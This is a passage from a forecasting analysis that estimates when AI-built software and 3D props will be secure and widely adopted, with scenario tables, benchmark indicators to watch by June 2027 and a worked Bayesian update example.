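| Software, central forecast | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| Security improves as fast as SWE-bench Pro scores did | September 2027 | March 2029 |
| The secure share starts at 28% | December 2028 | July 2030 |
| The question requires 99% of orders to pass | August 2029 | March 2031 |
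| Firms adopt as soon as applications work | May 2028 | March 2029 |
| The adoption lag is half as long | May 2028 | April 2029 |
| Props, central forecast | December 2028 | January 2032 |
| Props improve at half the recent Blender pace | April 2030 | May 2033 |
| Studios adopt as quickly as small firms | December 2028 | June 2030 |

The software rows leave out faster progress on working applications because it would hardly move the product median. If applications worked in five months instead of nine, security would still take 17 months. Someone who wants a more accurate date would therefore do better to study the share of applications that are secure, which few benchmarks measure.

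The row about firms that adopt early deserves more weight than its place in the table suggests. A shop owner can't see most security flaws, so she may well start using these products before they are secure. The usage question could then resolve yes while the criteria for the reference question are still unmet.

### What to watch until June 2027

The trends and judgements above imply rough values for the middle of 2027, so new results can count for or against them.

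| Result by June 2027 | Points to an earlier date | Points to a later date |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibe Code Bench* applications that pass every test | Above 90% | Below 70% |
| Automation rate on the Remote Labor Index | Above 85% | Below 60% |
| Working, secure code without a security instruction, on the test by Wu, Ge and colleagues | 60% or more | Below 35% |
| Generated props that technical artists accept without repair | Above 50% | Below 20% |
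| A vendor's promise to pay for losses from security flaws | On ordinary plans | Only with human review |

Bayes' rule turns a result into a new probability. The forecaster asks how likely the result would be if the forecast were going to come true, and how likely if it weren't. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The forecast that a product will meet the conditions of the software question by December 2027 has a probability of 30%. Suppose a model reaches 60% on the security test by June, up from about 25%. That result has perhaps a 60% chance of appearing by then if the forecast is going to come true, and perhaps a 20% chance if it isn't. Both figures are judgements, and they give a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the original odds of 0.43 by 3 gives odds of 1.29, which raises the probability to 56%.

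If someone runs the test on the new models and none reaches 60%, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, and the probability falls to 18%. If nobody runs the test, the probability should stay near 30%. Writing down both ratios in advance makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result in June.

Some impressive results should barely change the forecast. Mantell and Stewart reported a best score of 56% on *MirrorCode* in July 2026. A score of 80% next spring would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because it would be about as likely whether or not shop owners were about to get secure applications. The benchmark supplies a precise specification, which shop owners' orders lack.

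Forecasters also shouldn't multiply the ratios for several results from one new model. If a single release raises the scores on *Vibe Code Bench*, the Remote Labor Index and the security test, multiplying three ratios of 3 would raise a 30% forecast to 92%. Most of that increase would come from counting the same release three times. It is safer to use the ratio for the security test, which bears most directly on the date, and add only a little for the other two.
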